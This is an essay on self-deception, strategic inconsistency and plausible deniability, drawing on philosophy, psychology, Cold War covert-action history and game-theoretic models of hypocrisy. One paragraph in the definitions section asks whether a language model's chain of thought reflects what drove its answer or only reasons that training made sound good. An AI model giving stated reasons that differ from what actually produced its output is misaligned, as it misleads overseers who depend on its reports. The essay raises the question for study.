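# Plausible deniability and strategic inconsistency: acting on motives one does not believe one has

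## What is meant by acting on motives one does not endorse?

People and organisations sometimes profess a rule, break it in a way that serves them, and then deny having done so, apparently in good faith. Philosophers discuss part of this as self-deception, which means acquiring or keeping a belief against the evidence because of a motive rather than a simple error. Psychologists write about motivated reasoning, in which what the reasoner wants determines the conclusion, and about confabulation, a sincere but false account of why one acted. These subjects overlap when a person's explanation of their own conduct is sincere but wrong in a way that suits them.

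Zack_M_Davis (2020), in *Algorithmic Intent*, takes an example from a comment by someone writing as Caravelle. A player of an online game told teammates to hide a loophole from the game's administrators. The same player later protested, apparently sincerely, that nobody could have known the loophole was against the rules. The story is weak evidence, because it retells one person's recollection and no one can now check what the player was thinking. It is still useful because the protest conflicts with the earlier instruction. People don't usually hide things from administrators who they expect will approve.

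### Four players who look alike

Suppose the administrators know only that a team used the loophole and that one of its players now says nobody could have known. At least four states of mind could explain both facts.

| | What the player believes while using the loophole | What the player believes while protesting |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The administrators forbid this, or would if they saw it. | The same. The protest aims to mislead them. |
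| Avoided knowledge | They may forbid this, so better not to ask. | "I never knew", which is true. |
| Self-deception | This is probably fine, despite signs to the contrary that the player has seen and given little weight. | "Nobody could have known", against those same signs. |
| Honest mistake | This is allowed. | "Nobody could have known", which the evidence at the time supported. |

The same person can fit different rows at different times. Someone might know that a trick is illegal when they use it and sincerely believe a month later that it had seemed fine at the time. That is perhaps the most natural reading of the player in Davis's story, who seems to have expected trouble when hiding the loophole and to have forgotten that expectation by the time of the protest.

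The instruction to hide the loophole looks like a confession and nearly rules out an honest mistake, but it does not prove guilt. A player could think a trick is legal today and expect the administrators to close the loophole as soon as they heard of it. That player would also hide it, and could truthfully say that nobody had forbidden it.

Van Leeuwen's (2013) encyclopedia entry *Self-Deception* describes much the same set of cases, using a political candidate called Jeff. Jeff attacks his opponent for promoting measures that he says will damage public schools, though they would probably help them. In the first version, Jeff's campaign manager hands him a credible-looking report just before a debate, and Jeff believes it. In the second, the manager often slips him distorted documents, and Jeff is dimly aware of this but doesn't bother to check. In the third, Jeff wants something to attack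 with and has come to believe, against the evidence, that the measures are harmful. In the fourth, he knows they are good and lies. Voters hear the same attack in every version, and it does the same damage to the schools' defenders. Van Leeuwen places the self-deceived Jeff near the one who doesn't check, because both have bad habits that they could notice and correct. He leaves open whether failing to check is as bad as lying.

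Avoided knowledge differs from self-deception mostly in the evidence the person already holds. In what Van Leeuwen calls wilful ignorance, someone protects a comforting belief by avoiding situations that might unsettle it, and does not yet have evidence that the belief is false. Strategic ignorance, a closely related idea, means avoiding information because having it would create a duty or a liability. The player who never asks the administrators is strategically ignorant in this sense, since an answer would bind the whole team. The self-deceiver, by contrast, already has evidence against the belief. Van Leeuwen's main example is a businesswoman who has seen her balance sheets and heard her customers complain, and is capable of reading these signs. But she wants the business to succeed and would feel ashamed if it failed, so she maintains that things are improving and takes out a loan on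 that basis.

Van Leeuwen quotes a more exact definition from the philosopher Alfred Mele. On Mele's account a person is self-deceived in acquiring a belief if four conditions hold:

1. the belief is false;
2. the person treats data that bear on it, or seem to, in a way that some motive biases;
3. this biased treatment causes the belief, and not by some freak route;
4. the data the person has at the time support the opposite belief better.

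Mele offers these as sufficient conditions, so there may be other ways to deceive oneself. They do not require the person to believe the truth at some hidden level. Philosophers disagree about whether self-deception requires such a belief and how one mind could hold it alongside the false one.

An onlooker can check only some of Mele's conditions in the player's case. The belief that nobody could have known looks false, and the player had good evidence against it in their own instruction to keep quiet. But no administrator can observe whether a wish to be innocent shaped how the player handled that evidence, because a player who had simply forgotten it would protest just as sincerely.

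Self-deception differs from wishful thinking, in which a desire also produces the belief but the person typically has no compelling evidence against it. Van Leeuwen also distinguishes self-deception from a general tendency to think too well of oneself, which does not depend on any particular desire. In "twisted" self-deception, people believe what they do not want to be true, like the jealous husband who is convinced without evidence that his faithful wife is cheating. A motive can therefore distort a belief without the belief doing the person any obvious good.

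Someone can also sincerely report a belief they don't hold. The entry on self-deception at LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, quotes an essayist's conversation with a woman who said she had once been an atheist, had decided to act as if she believed in God, and had in time come to believe. The essayist noticed that she spoke only of what her belief did for her and never of what God would do, and concluded that she only believed that she believed. Her choice of words is thin evidence for this, since plenty of religious people talk about what their faith does for them. But the same kind of mistake is possible in the game, where someone who says "I thought it was allowed" can be sincerely wrong about what they thought at the time.

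### Reasons, motives and deniability

A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow and punishes them for breaking. Defection means taking a private gain by breaking a norm or agreement that others are keeping. It matters that others are keeping it, because if every team in the game uses the loophole, no team gains an edge, and using it is closer to keeping up with the other teams than to cheating.

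A stated reason is the reason an agent gives, to others or to itself, for what it did. The operative motive is the factor that drove the behaviour, so changing it would have changed the behaviour, which gives a test, at least in principle. Suppose the player's stated reason is "we thought it was allowed". If the player would have reported the same loophole to the administrators within the hour had it helped a rival team, then the advantage to the player's own team was an operative motive for keeping quiet, whatever the player thought about the rules.

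A hidden motive is one that influences an agent's action without the agent recognising or endorsing it. Someone who notices their own envy and acts on it anyway has an unwelcome motive, but it isn't hidden. An agent with a hidden motive can still act on the reason they state. The businesswoman takes out the loan because she expects profits, but she expects them because her wish to succeed biases her reading of the accounts. Without that wish, she would not expect profits and would not borrow. If asked why she borrowed, she could answer truthfully as far as she knows and still leave out the factor that mattered most.

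The same two terms raise a question about language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many of them write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Many have also been trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high score. Does the written reasoning describe what produced the answer, or has training favoured reasons that merely read well?

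An agent has plausible deniability when it can deny knowledge or intent and the available evidence cannot refute the denial. This depends on what other people can show, so all four players in the table can have it, including the honest one. A teammate who forwards the instruction to the administrators can remove most of a player's deniability without changing what the player believes.

The last term, strategic inconsistency, is a working label, not an established one. It means a mismatch between what an agent professes and what it does, in a pattern that favors the agent's interests. Someone who misremembers a rule only when it would work against them is strategically inconsistent, whether or not they are lying. Misremembering rules at random does not qualify, because those errors would sometimes hurt the person making them.

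### Where the term "plausible deniability" comes from

The term "plausible deniability" grew out of American covert action. According to the State Department's *Psychological and Political Warfare*, the National Security Council, which advises the president on security policy, approved the directive NSC 10/2 on 17 June 1948. The directive (reprinted in CIA, 1994) made the CIA responsible for covert operations, including propaganda, sabotage and help for underground resistance movements. It defined these as operations planned so that no unauthorised person could see that the government was responsible, and so that "if uncovered the US Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them". The Council kept the phrase in NSC 5412/2, the basic authority for covert action from 1955 to 1970. The Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975), a Senate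 report, describes how "plausible denial" began as a way to keep operations from being traced to the United States and grew into a way to mask the decisions of the president and his senior staff. Subordinates failed to inform their superiors fully, so that the superiors could deny knowledge. Officials used euphemism for the same purpose, and the group that reviewed covert operations served as a "circuit breaker" that kept the operations out of the Oval Office.

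The Church Committee's chapter on the Congo gives an extreme example. In August 1960 President Eisenhower's security adviser, Gordon Gray, told the reviewing group that the president felt very strongly about the need for "very straightforward action" against Patrice Lumumba, the Congolese premier. The next day the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, cabled the agency's officer in Leopoldville that Lumumba's "removal" was an urgent and prime objective, which could have meant removal from office. Richard Bissell, who ran the agency's covert operations, testified that he believed the cable was a roundabout way of saying that the president wanted Lumumba killed. The agency later delivered lethal substances to its Congo station, though the committee found no evidence that anyone used them on him. The senators thought it likely that Dulles had taken the president's words as authority for an assassination,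 but the testimony and records conflicted on whether the president had meant them that way. They wrote that high-level hostility to Lumumba may have been intended to start an assassination operation and that "at the least it engendered such an operation".

That phrase allows for a plot that nobody at the top quite ordered, but the arrangement around it was deliberate. Officials wrote deniability into a directive, set up a committee to stand between the president and the operations, and chose words that could be read innocently. Someone in the chain always knew what the "removal" of Lumumba might involve, even if the president did not.

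The player had no staff and no directive. The same person gave the instruction to hide the loophole and later made the denial, and if the story is right, nobody planned for the two to fit together. Yet the player ended up roughly where the 1948 directive meant to put the government, with the benefit of the act and an answer ready for anyone who asked. Deliberate planning seems a poor explanation, because a person who set out to fool themselves would know about the scheme. But a habit can persist without anyone having chosen it, if people who break a rule and sincerely deny it fare better than people who break it and lie.

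## Why can breaking a rule pay more for someone who sincerely professes it?

People tend to go easier on someone who breaks a rule without meaning to. In an experiment in *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others*, a psychology paper on moral judgement, participants rated the wrongness of deliberate violations at 4.8 on average and accidental ones at 3.4. *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, a paper on punishment in organisations, offers an explanation. A deliberate offender knew the norm and ignored it, while someone who broke it unintentionally may only need to hear that it exists. Onlookers may even see heavy punishment of an honest mistake as wrong.

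This leniency benefits anyone who breaks a rule for gain. Others punish the breach less if they take it for a mistake, and a person who believes it was a mistake doesn't have to pretend.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. An agent who breaks a rule can expect

Payoff = g − d[sH + (1 − s)L] − c

where g is the gain, d is the chance that others detect the breach, and s is the chance that they then judge it deliberate. H is the heavy penalty for a deliberate breach and L the light one for a mistake. The last term, c, covers the agent's own costs. Let g = 10, d = 0.5, H = 40 and L = 4.

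| | s | c | Payoff with two penalties | Payoff with one penalty of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open defector | 1 | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Conscious liar | 0.4 | 1 | −0.2 | −3 |
| Sincere self-deceiver | 0.1 | 3 | 3.2 | −5 |
| Cooperator | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The liar loses 1 through the effort of keeping a story straight. The self-deceiver loses 3 because false beliefs lead to bad decisions. For example, a player who truly thinks a loophole is legal might use it while an administrator is watching. But the self-deceiver's average penalty when caught is only 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6, and the group catches half of all breaches, so the payoff is 10 − 3.8 − 3 = 3.2.

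Self-deception beats lying here only because the chance of detection is above about 19 per cent. Below that, few people would ask for an explanation, and the false beliefs would still harm the self-deceiver more than lying harms the liar. The self-deceiver also does worse than the cooperator once s, the share of sincere denials that people see through, exceeds about 28 per cent. The gap between 0.4 and 0.1 assumes that people who believe their own story are more convincing, which needs separate evidence.

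A group could remove the advantage by imposing a penalty of 24 for every breach, whatever the excuse. Everyone who broke the rule would then be worse off for it, and the self-deceiver would lose the most, because they would still lose 3 from holding false beliefs, which would no longer reduce the penalty. But someone who broke the rule by honest mistake would also face a penalty of 24 instead of 4.

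For some offences, some groups impose the same penalty whether or not the offender meant the harm, a rule known as strict liability. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) discusses a search for such rules in old ethnographies. Of the 38 societies with relevant information, 16 had one, typically for homicide. The paper also describes an experiment across ten societies, which included a story about a man who puts insecticide in a water source believing it is safe. People in Los Angeles excused such mistakes almost completely, while people in some other societies judged the man nearly as bad as if he had known.

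Barrett and Saxe doubt that any culture ignores intent for every offence. Every society in that experiment accepted some excuses for hitting a man, such as self-defence. They think the importance of intent depends heavily on the offence and the reason for judging it. If the payoff argument is right, people should deceive themselves more about offences where innocent intent greatly reduces blame, and less about killing. Data on blame alone can't test that prediction.

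### Hanson's sly rule bender

In a blog post called *Homo Hypocritus*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that humans have such large brains mainly because they benefit from bending rules. Primates that live in larger groups have bigger brains, and a chimpanzee who manages coalitions well gets more food and mates. But isolated nomadic foragers, whom Hanson treats as a clue to ancestral life, suppress open dominance. They enforce norms about sharing food, avoiding violence and deciding things together, and they punish bragging or giving orders with avoidance, exile or even death. If this enforcement works, political cunning should bring very little benefit, and Hanson's proposal is meant to explain why humans kept their energy-intensive brains anyway.

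Hanson's answer is that norms put into words have unclear edges. How much food, of what quality and how conveniently offered, counts as sharing? He lists five ways in which a clever person can gain from such doubts (the food examples are only illustrations):

- **Unnormed:** play coalition politics over matters that no norm covers, such as who forages with whom.
- **Skirt:** stay close to the edge of a violation without crossing it, for instance by sharing promptly but keeping the best cuts.
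- **Cover:** influence whether observers report an act, perhaps by being generous to the one person who saw it.
- **Frame:** argue like a lawyer about whether an act breaks the norm. Was the honey really a meal?
- **Conspire:** form a coalition that agrees how to interpret doubtful acts in public.

Hanson adds that most norms come with a further norm against consciously trying to evade them. In the worked example, this further norm corresponds to the gap between H and L. Self-deception adds little when people play politics where no norm applies, because they aren't breaking a rule. It helps much more in the other four cases, and Hanson suggests that foragers might sincerely believe they "tell it like it is" while unconsciously acting, reporting and taking sides to their own advantage.

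In *Homo Hypocritus Signals*, from April 2010, Hanson extended the idea to modern life. He wrote that school and medicine are ways to signal abilities and loyalties, rather than being about learning and health, and that people signal unconsciously because their ancestors were harsh on anyone who did it openly. Hal Finney, commenting on the post, asked why the conscious mind should remain unaware of these motives. A later forum post, *Generalizing From One Example & Evolutionary Game Theory*, suggests that people predict others partly by imagining themselves in the same position, so those unaware of their own tendency to defect will not account for it in others. The post acknowledges that people probably also use unconscious processes to model others, which weakens the argument. One reader compared the conscious mind to a public relations department, which does best not to know about the lies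 because humans are passable lie detectors. That reader's argument concerns s, the chance of a guilty verdict, whereas Hanson's concerns the size of the discount for innocence.

As evidence that people like having room to bend rules, Hanson points out that they often choose complicated rules over clear ones. For example, foragers forbid sex with far more relatives than genetics requires, and punish sorcery as aggression without concrete evidence that anyone performed it. He reports that Robin Dunbar, known for his work on social explanations of brain size, found the hypothesis close to his own view and suggested the incest example. The evidence is weak because people could have many reasons for complicated kinship rules, and a rule that gives clever people room to argue need not exist for that purpose.

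Incest is also an awkward case for the argument that sincere believers can gain more from breaking a rule. *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains* describes experiments in which people judged accidental incest with a long-lost sibling more harshly than accidentally poisoning a cousin who had an undisclosed peanut allergy. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that Malagasy people expect catastrophe after incest even if the couple did not know they were related, though they understand the difference between knowing and not knowing. A sincere "we had no idea" seems to be a weaker excuse here than elsewhere. Hanson's point about incest partly holds, because arguing over which cousins the rule covers does not require ignorance.

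### What keeps the pretence going?

The benefit to one rule-breaker doesn't explain why a whole society keeps professing one thing and doing another. In *Why Pretend?*, Hanson calls the professed behaviour X and the actual behaviour Y, lists nineteen questions that a full explanation would have to answer, and admits that he doesn't have one. The questions imply conditions for a stable equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Y has to benefit the person who does it, while others have to prefer associates who do X. People must do better by professing X than by admitting to Y. They must either not learn how common Y is or learn it without anything changing. Most of those who notice must keep quiet, and a full explanation should also cover why a few speak up.

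There is decent evidence that people who break a rule can be judged less harshly if they professed it than if they admitted to being flexible about it. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies, with 3,545 participants in all, comparing speakers who said it is never okay to lie with speakers who said it sometimes is. Both then told equivalent lies. People judged the flexible speakers more harshly, by roughly a third to seven tenths of a standard deviation across five of the studies. Few participants rejected all lying themselves, but they took the absolute stance as a sign of future honesty, even when the speaker had lied. Other participants, including US government officials, expected that admitting flexibility would harm the speaker.

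This helps explain why people profess strict rules, at least about honesty, but not why they would believe themselves, since a conscious liar who says "never lie" gets the same credit. Huppert and colleagues also review earlier work in which people judged hypocrites more harshly than wrongdoers who had taken no stance, so staying silent, where possible, may be the best option.

The failure to learn is harder to explain. In the worked example, sincere denial helps the rule-breaker only while people believe most such denials. If it works, more people should come to do it, their neighbours should grow suspicious, and s should rise until the advantage disappears. Hanson offers partial answers. Unconscious coordination is hard to verify, people who believe that X is common make better junior associates, and anyone who exposes a member of a hidden coalition risks retaliation from the rest. He concedes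 that such stories usually answer some of the questions by assuming answers to others.

### When the worst behave like the best

Hallman and Spiro (2022), in *A Theory of Hypocrisy*, drop the requirement that people fail to learn. Their paper presents a signalling model, a game in which each player knows something private and the others infer it from what the player does. Each person has a type t between 0 and 1. Type 0 is the one society most admires and type 1 the one it most despises, and every type is equally common. Everyone chooses a public action x on the same scale, with x = 0 as the norm. In letters that avoid a clash with the earlier formula, their payoff is

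u = −C(|t − x|) + λE(x)

C is the private cost of pretending to be something else, and it rises with the distance between a person's type and their action. E(x) is the esteem that others give to action x. A person known to be type t gets esteem of −t, so E(x) is minus the average type of the people who choose x. Everyone knows the mix of types and infers correctly from it. λ is the weight people put on esteem.

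The outcome depends on the shape of C. In an earlier model by the economist B. Douglas Bernheim, C rises slowly for small pretences and steeply for large ones. If people care enough about esteem, those close to the norm conform by pretending to meet it fully, while those far from it mostly don't. Hallman and Spiro reverse the assumption, so that the first step away from honesty adds the most to C and each further step adds less. Someone who has already begun to pretend may as well pretend fully.

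With costs of this shape, everyone is honest as long as λ is below 1. When λ is above 1, there is a single equilibrium, in which the truly virtuous and some of the most despised follow the norm, but nobody in between follows it fully. People moderately far from the norm may pretend to be somewhat closer to it than they are, while people close to it behave honestly because even a small pretence would cost them too much.

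Their smallest example has three types, at 0, ½ and 1, with a cost equal to the square root of the distance and λ = 4/3. If a fraction p of the worst type pretends to be virtuous, esteem at the norm is −p/(1 + p). A member of the worst type gets −4/3 by being honest and −1 − (4/3) × p/(1 + p) by pretending, which are equal when p = 1/3. If fewer pretended, following the norm would earn more esteem, so others of the worst type would start pretending, and if more pretended, some would gain by being honest. The middle type stays honest because pretending has a cost of about 0.71 and brings extra esteem worth only a third. 4/9 of the population follows the norm, and a quarter of those people are hypocrites. If λ were 3/2, half of the worst type would pretend.

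Everyone in this society knows that one in four people who appear virtuous is a fraud, but they can't tell which. The virtuous can't easily escape suspicion, because even a slight first step away from the norm would hurt them a lot. In a conformist society, by contrast, someone who follows the norm is either virtuous or nearly so.

The model therefore shows how hypocrisy could last among people who understand it well. But its hypocrites know they are hypocrites, like the conscious liar in the worked example, and the model doesn't explain why they would believe what they profess. It also depends on a cost curve that the paper does not measure. Hallman and Spiro speculate that the shape fits matters of moral conviction and deep identity, such as hiding one's religion. They also cite die-rolling experiments, which they describe as showing that people who lie about their roll lie as much as they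 can. The evidence is less clear-cut than that description suggests, since one paper in their own reference list is about partial lying in such games.

### Could hypocrisy be an accident?

There is a simpler explanation for the mismatch between what people profess and what they do. In a passage from *Hypocrisy* that Hanson quotes in *The Accidental Hypocrite*, the psychologist Robert Kurzban argues that the brain systems behind moral condemnation differ from those behind behaviour. An organism with one unified system would act as it spoke, but human brains consist of specialised systems, so speech and action often conflict. This explanation assumes only that full consistency is hard to achieve, and doesn't require a history of sly foragers.

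Hanson replies that the parts of a mind coordinate remarkably well when it matters. He thinks humans would closely follow the norms they profess if evolution had favoured it. Instead, people unconsciously monitor when others would notice a violation, and even arrange circumstances with their associates so that nobody does. He and Kurzban disagree partly about degree. Kurzban accepts that some mental systems work like a press secretary and hold useful beliefs rather than accurate ones, while Hanson thinks a large part of the mind evolved to do this.

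Skill at hypocrisy doesn't prove that people evolved for it, since people also use computers with great skill and didn't evolve to do that. But the two theories make different predictions. If mismatches between what people profess and what they do come only from poor integration, they should hurt the person about as often as they help, and they shouldn't depend on who is watching. On Hanson's view, they should be most common where the gain is large and the risk of exposure is small.

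Even that pattern would leave room for a mixed account. Suppose that mismatches arise at random. People soon notice the ones that harm them, or have them pointed out by others, and correct them. They have no reason to look for the ones that benefit them. After some years, most of the remaining mismatches would benefit them, even though no part of the mind was working towards that result.

Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno found that people's leniency towards their own transgressions disappeared when their minds were busy (Northeastern University, 2008). This suggests that excusing oneself takes mental effort. If double standards came from a failure to connect two systems, keeping the mind busy should have left them in place or made them worse.

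Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, found the same thing, but not in every condition. They asked 150 Chinese undergraduates to rate how acceptable their own and other people's transgressions were. Controls rated their own about 0.50 points more acceptable than other people's. Students who had to hold a string such as "f594jn8" in memory showed almost no gap (0.03), but those tired out by naming the colours of words while ignoring their meanings showed a gap of 1.01. In a follow-up with 208 students, unpleasant pictures reversed the effect of the memory task, so that the gap was larger with the task than in the control condition (1.24 against 0.99).

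A third study measured behaviour using students who chose a random draw as the fair way to divide two tasks. They always drew the maths problems, but could then quietly give themselves the picture game. The memory task made students in a neutral mood less likely to switch, but made no clear difference to those in a bad mood. So the double standard sometimes depends on spare mental capacity, which counts against it being purely accidental, but fatigue and bad mood can also increase it. Some of the differences are very large for psychology (about three standard deviations between the memory and fatigue groups in the first study), which is a reason to replicate the studies.

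Hanson and Kurzban differ most over the chance of detection, which none of these studies varied. A better test would change only how likely others are to notice a breach and measure whether people's sincere beliefs about the rule change too. Even a clear change wouldn't show that the habit evolved, let alone that it explains the size of the human brain, because people could have learned from years of praise and blame which breaches others tolerate.

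## How can one mind act on something it does not believe?

A person who would gain from a false belief still needs some way to acquire it. Forgetting may explain the player in the online game, who hid the loophole and later protested, but it can't explain someone whose words and actions conflict in the same week. *Modular Mind* (2018), a blog post, retells an example from Kurzban's book *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*. Fred has terminal cancer, but he tells people that he will surprise the doctors and recover fully, and that he doesn't even need his painful weekly treatments. He still goes to them, and says he does so to appease his sister.

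### The two paradoxes

Philosophers traditionally modelled self-deception on lying to someone else. A friend who lies to Fred about Fred's cancer believes that Fred is dying and intends him to believe otherwise. If Fred does this to himself, he has to be both the liar and the person deceived, which creates two problems. The static paradox is that he ends up believing both that he will die of the cancer and that he won't. The dynamic paradox is that he must know what he is doing to carry out a plan to fool himself, but knowing would make the plan fail.

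According to Deweese-Boyd (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Deception*, the model still appeals to people because it distinguishes self-deception from plain error and explains why we hold self-deceivers responsible. A few philosophers have accepted the paradoxes and concluded that self-deception is impossible.

The static paradox is easier to resolve than the dynamic one. Someone can believe that the meeting is on Tuesday and also that Tuesday is free, as long as they never connect the two beliefs. In *Self-deception as omission*, Gibson (2020) is almost certain of holding some such pair of beliefs, and sees the real difficulty as the dynamic paradox of how anyone could deliberately come to believe what they already think is false.

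One answer is to spread the process over time. Deweese-Boyd describes an official who destroys the records of her own illegal conduct and plants false diary entries, knowing she will probably forget having done so. When investigators arrive a year later, she reads the diary and sincerely believes she is innocent. The plan relies on ordinary forgetting, so she never believes that she is guilty and that she is innocent at the same time. But many people deceive themselves in an instant, like a philosopher who reads accurate criticisms in a rejection letter and remains sure that the article is excellent. This explanation doesn't fit Fred either, because he has to keep up his denial between treatments.

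### Davidson's boundary

In the 1980s the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed instead that the mind is divided. On his view, Fred's belief that he is dying gives him the motive to believe that he will recover, and the two beliefs can coexist because a boundary in his mind keeps them apart. Others, such as David Pears, went further and treated the deceiving part as a separate centre of agency.

This seems to fit Fred well. He goes to hospital because of the belief on one side of the boundary, and what he tells his friends comes from the belief on the other. But Davidson located the irrationality in drawing the boundary, and Gibson asks whether the person draws it on purpose. If Fred draws it on purpose, he must know what he is hiding, and the dynamic paradox returns. If he doesn't, it is unclear why the boundary falls where it would comfort him, or why anyone should hold him responsible for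 it.

Making the hidden part a full agent doesn't help. The philosopher Neil Levy points out that something else in Fred's head would then be deceiving the conscious Fred. According to Deweese-Boyd, even philosophers who think self-deception is intentional agree that they should use only "innocent" divisions of the mind, which psychology already needs to explain ordinary behaviour. Some psychologists claim that people can flexibly pursue goals they aren't aware of, which might provide such a division. That research is controversial, and other philosophers doubt that it applies to self-deception.

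Fred's own words are also a problem for the boundary explanation. He says he will surprise the doctors, so he knows what they expect. The part of him that talks to friends has the prognosis but doesn't believe it, and a boundary that only kept information out would not explain this denial.

### Mele's bias without a plan

In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) argued that comparing self-deception to lying makes it more puzzling than it needs to be. His account doesn't require Fred to believe that he is dying or to intend to deceive anyone. Fred wants to live, and this affects how he handles evidence. He takes a good morning as a sign of recovery, and he more easily remembers the cousin who outlived her prognosis than the cousins who didn't. He may deliberately reread an encouraging article, but to find out about recovery, not to acquire a false belief.

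Mele can explain why Fred still goes to hospital by using his answer to a similar case. In the philosopher Amélie Rorty's example, Dr Androvna is a cancer specialist who believes that she doesn't have cancer. Yet she draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters, as if she were about to leave. Mele suggests that she may think there is a significant chance she has cancer, which is compatible with believing that she doesn't. He later added this kind of conscious suspicion to his list of sufficient conditions. He also added that the person must reach the belief by what seems to them to be careful reasoning, and be wrong to think that the reasoning was properly directed.

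Going to treatment can make sense for Fred even if he only slightly suspects that he needs it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each treatment causes him 1 unit of misery and spares him 50 if he needs it. Going then makes sense whenever the chance that he needs it is above 2 per cent, so he could be 90 per cent sure that he will recover without treatment and still be sensible to go. His attendance is therefore weak evidence that he secretly believes he is dying.

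His remark about his sister is weak evidence too, though *Modular Mind* takes it as a sign that he subconsciously knows the truth. The example doesn't include what he would do if his sister stopped asking. If he stopped going, then appeasing her was his real motive, and he would be a man who thinks he is well and puts up with a painful treatment to keep the peace. If he kept going, his stated reason would be wrong, or at least incomplete.

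The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that people want many things to be true without coming to believe them, so it is unclear why a wish should bias belief in some cases and not in others. Mele answers that it depends on how much each kind of mistake would harm the person. Deweese-Boyd gives the example of Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and doesn't want to learn that its makers exploit farmers. If he wrongly thinks the chocolate is fine, he loses little, so he demands a lot of evidence before giving it up. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, the same mistake could ruin his credibility, and he would pay more attention to the warning signs.

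By the same reasoning, Fred's treatments make his denial less harmful, because he still gets whatever help the hospital can give while believing that he will recover. His confidence should weaken if acting on it meant giving up the treatment. Bermúdez replies that people often avoid self-deception even when the consequences favour it. This is fair, but a theory that relies on intention has a similar gap, because it must also explain why people form such intentions only in some cases and why only some of them succeed.

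Critics also doubt that suspicion can explain every conflict. Deweese-Boyd describes Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results and feels a flash of dread when her teacher emails her about her performance. Some philosophers conclude that she knows she is failing, and that "I'm doing well" is something other than a belief, perhaps a pretence. Others think she falsely believes that she believes she is doing well, like the woman in the earlier LessWrong example who spoke about God. But if Ellen knows her grades are bad, it is hard to see how she is deceived about them. Her dread doesn't show that she knows, because students also dread results they are unsure about.

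Robert Lockie raised a more awkward problem, which Gibson endorses. One of Mele's own examples is Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died. She dwells on memories of him playing with her alone, avoids memories of him playing with her brothers, and comes to believe that he loved her best. The memories she prefers are pleasant in themselves, so she can choose them without thinking about what they prove. But a number on a lab report is unpleasant to Fred only because of what it means, so to avoid it because it is unpleasant, he must already have understood it as bad news.

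Lockie's objection seems too strong when Fred hasn't opened the envelope, because he can dread it without knowing what is inside. The objection has more force once he has read the report and explains it away.

### Gibson's omission

Gibson's solution is to separate how Fred gets the belief from how he keeps it. The belief can arise automatically. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people immediately think that the ball costs ten cents. Nobody chooses this thought, but anyone can check it and find that the answer is five cents. On Gibson's account, people deceive themselves when they hold a belief and, because they want it to be true, intentionally fail to seek, recognise or appreciate the available evidence against it. Gibson presents this as one common route to self-deception among others.

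A 1992 experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez shows how this can begin. Participants dipped a strip of paper in their saliva to test for an enzyme deficiency that the researchers had made up. The strip never changed colour. Those told that this meant they were healthy tended to accept the result, while those told that it meant a deficiency waited longer, dipped the strip again, and even shook it or put it in their mouths. Gibson doesn't count the participants who accepted the good result as self-deceived, because their belief was justified and there was nothing more to find out.

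Gibson then imagines a patient who is ill and takes a test that often gives a false negative the first time, though repeat tests are reliable. If she gets a negative result and believes she is healthy, she is only misinformed. She is deceiving herself if she avoids asking how reliable the test is because she likes the result.

This avoids the dynamic paradox for her, because she never sets out to acquire the belief. But it blurs the line between self-deception and avoided knowledge, because she doesn't have the evidence against her belief and has only failed to look for it. Gibson accepts this, and requires only that the evidence be available in the world.

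Gibson's account fits Fred less easily, because his doctors have already given him the evidence. He fails to appreciate it, and it is hard to see how he could do so intentionally without noticing what the evidence shows. The account also explains more about why Fred's denial lasts than about why he goes to hospital. Explaining that would probably require adding Mele's suspicion to the account.

Deception doesn't have to be intentional. An older edition of Deweese-Boyd's entry describes an argument by the philosopher David Livingstone Smith about the mirror orchid, which attracts male wasps by looking and smelling like a female. The orchid can't intend anything, but its deception isn't accidental. Smith suggests that people may have a neural mechanism whose function is to keep certain true information from shaping their beliefs. If so, self-deception would serve a purpose without anyone planning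 it.

### Kurzban's press secretary

Kurzban's account has a similar structure. He calls the brain's specialised systems modules, each of which processes information for some function. Specialised tools tend to be efficient, which is why different finches have different beaks. A module need not sit in one place in the brain. Kurzban thinks many modules are like phone apps, which nobody could remove individually by drilling a hole in the phone.

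These systems don't share all their information, and people are conscious of only some of them. Kurzban's evidence includes patients with surgically separated brain hemispheres and people who couldn't give reasons for their moral judgements. If information sharing is also limited in ordinary brains, one system can guide an action while the system that explains it lacks the relevant facts.

Kurzban compares the speaking system to a press secretary, whose job is to make an employer look good. A press secretary is sometimes better off not knowing what the employer knows. Someone who has never heard of a planned invasion can deny it without lying. The officials whom the Church Committee investigated deliberately kept their superiors ignorant. On Kurzban's account, natural selection could have produced a similar arrangement in the mind without anyone designing it.

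Kurzban thinks one module in Fred's mind registers how serious the disease is and keeps sending him to hospital. Another manages his relationships and produces the claim that he will recover. The claim helps because friends have limited time and money, and tend to invest in people who will be around to return the favour. Kurzban thinks Fred's optimism might make a marginal difference, but he doesn't think friends would abandon a dying man.

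He rejects the more familiar explanation that Fred is protecting his feelings, because natural selection favours reproductive success and not happiness as such. He draws on the psychologists Mark Leary and Deborah Downs, who see self-esteem as a gauge of how much other people value us. On this view, making oneself feel better is like pushing the needle on a fuel gauge, which doesn't fill the tank. But Fred can want comfort even if natural selection never favoured comfort for its own sake, just as people want sweets that do them no good. The proposed benefit of Fred's denial is also uncertain, because friends often help a dying person, and denial might mean he gets less of that help.

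If Kurzban is right, neither paradox arises, because two systems can hold conflicting information without any part of Fred believing both things, and nobody has to intend the result. Kurzban accepts that there may then be no answer to what Fred "really" believes.

### A self to deceive?

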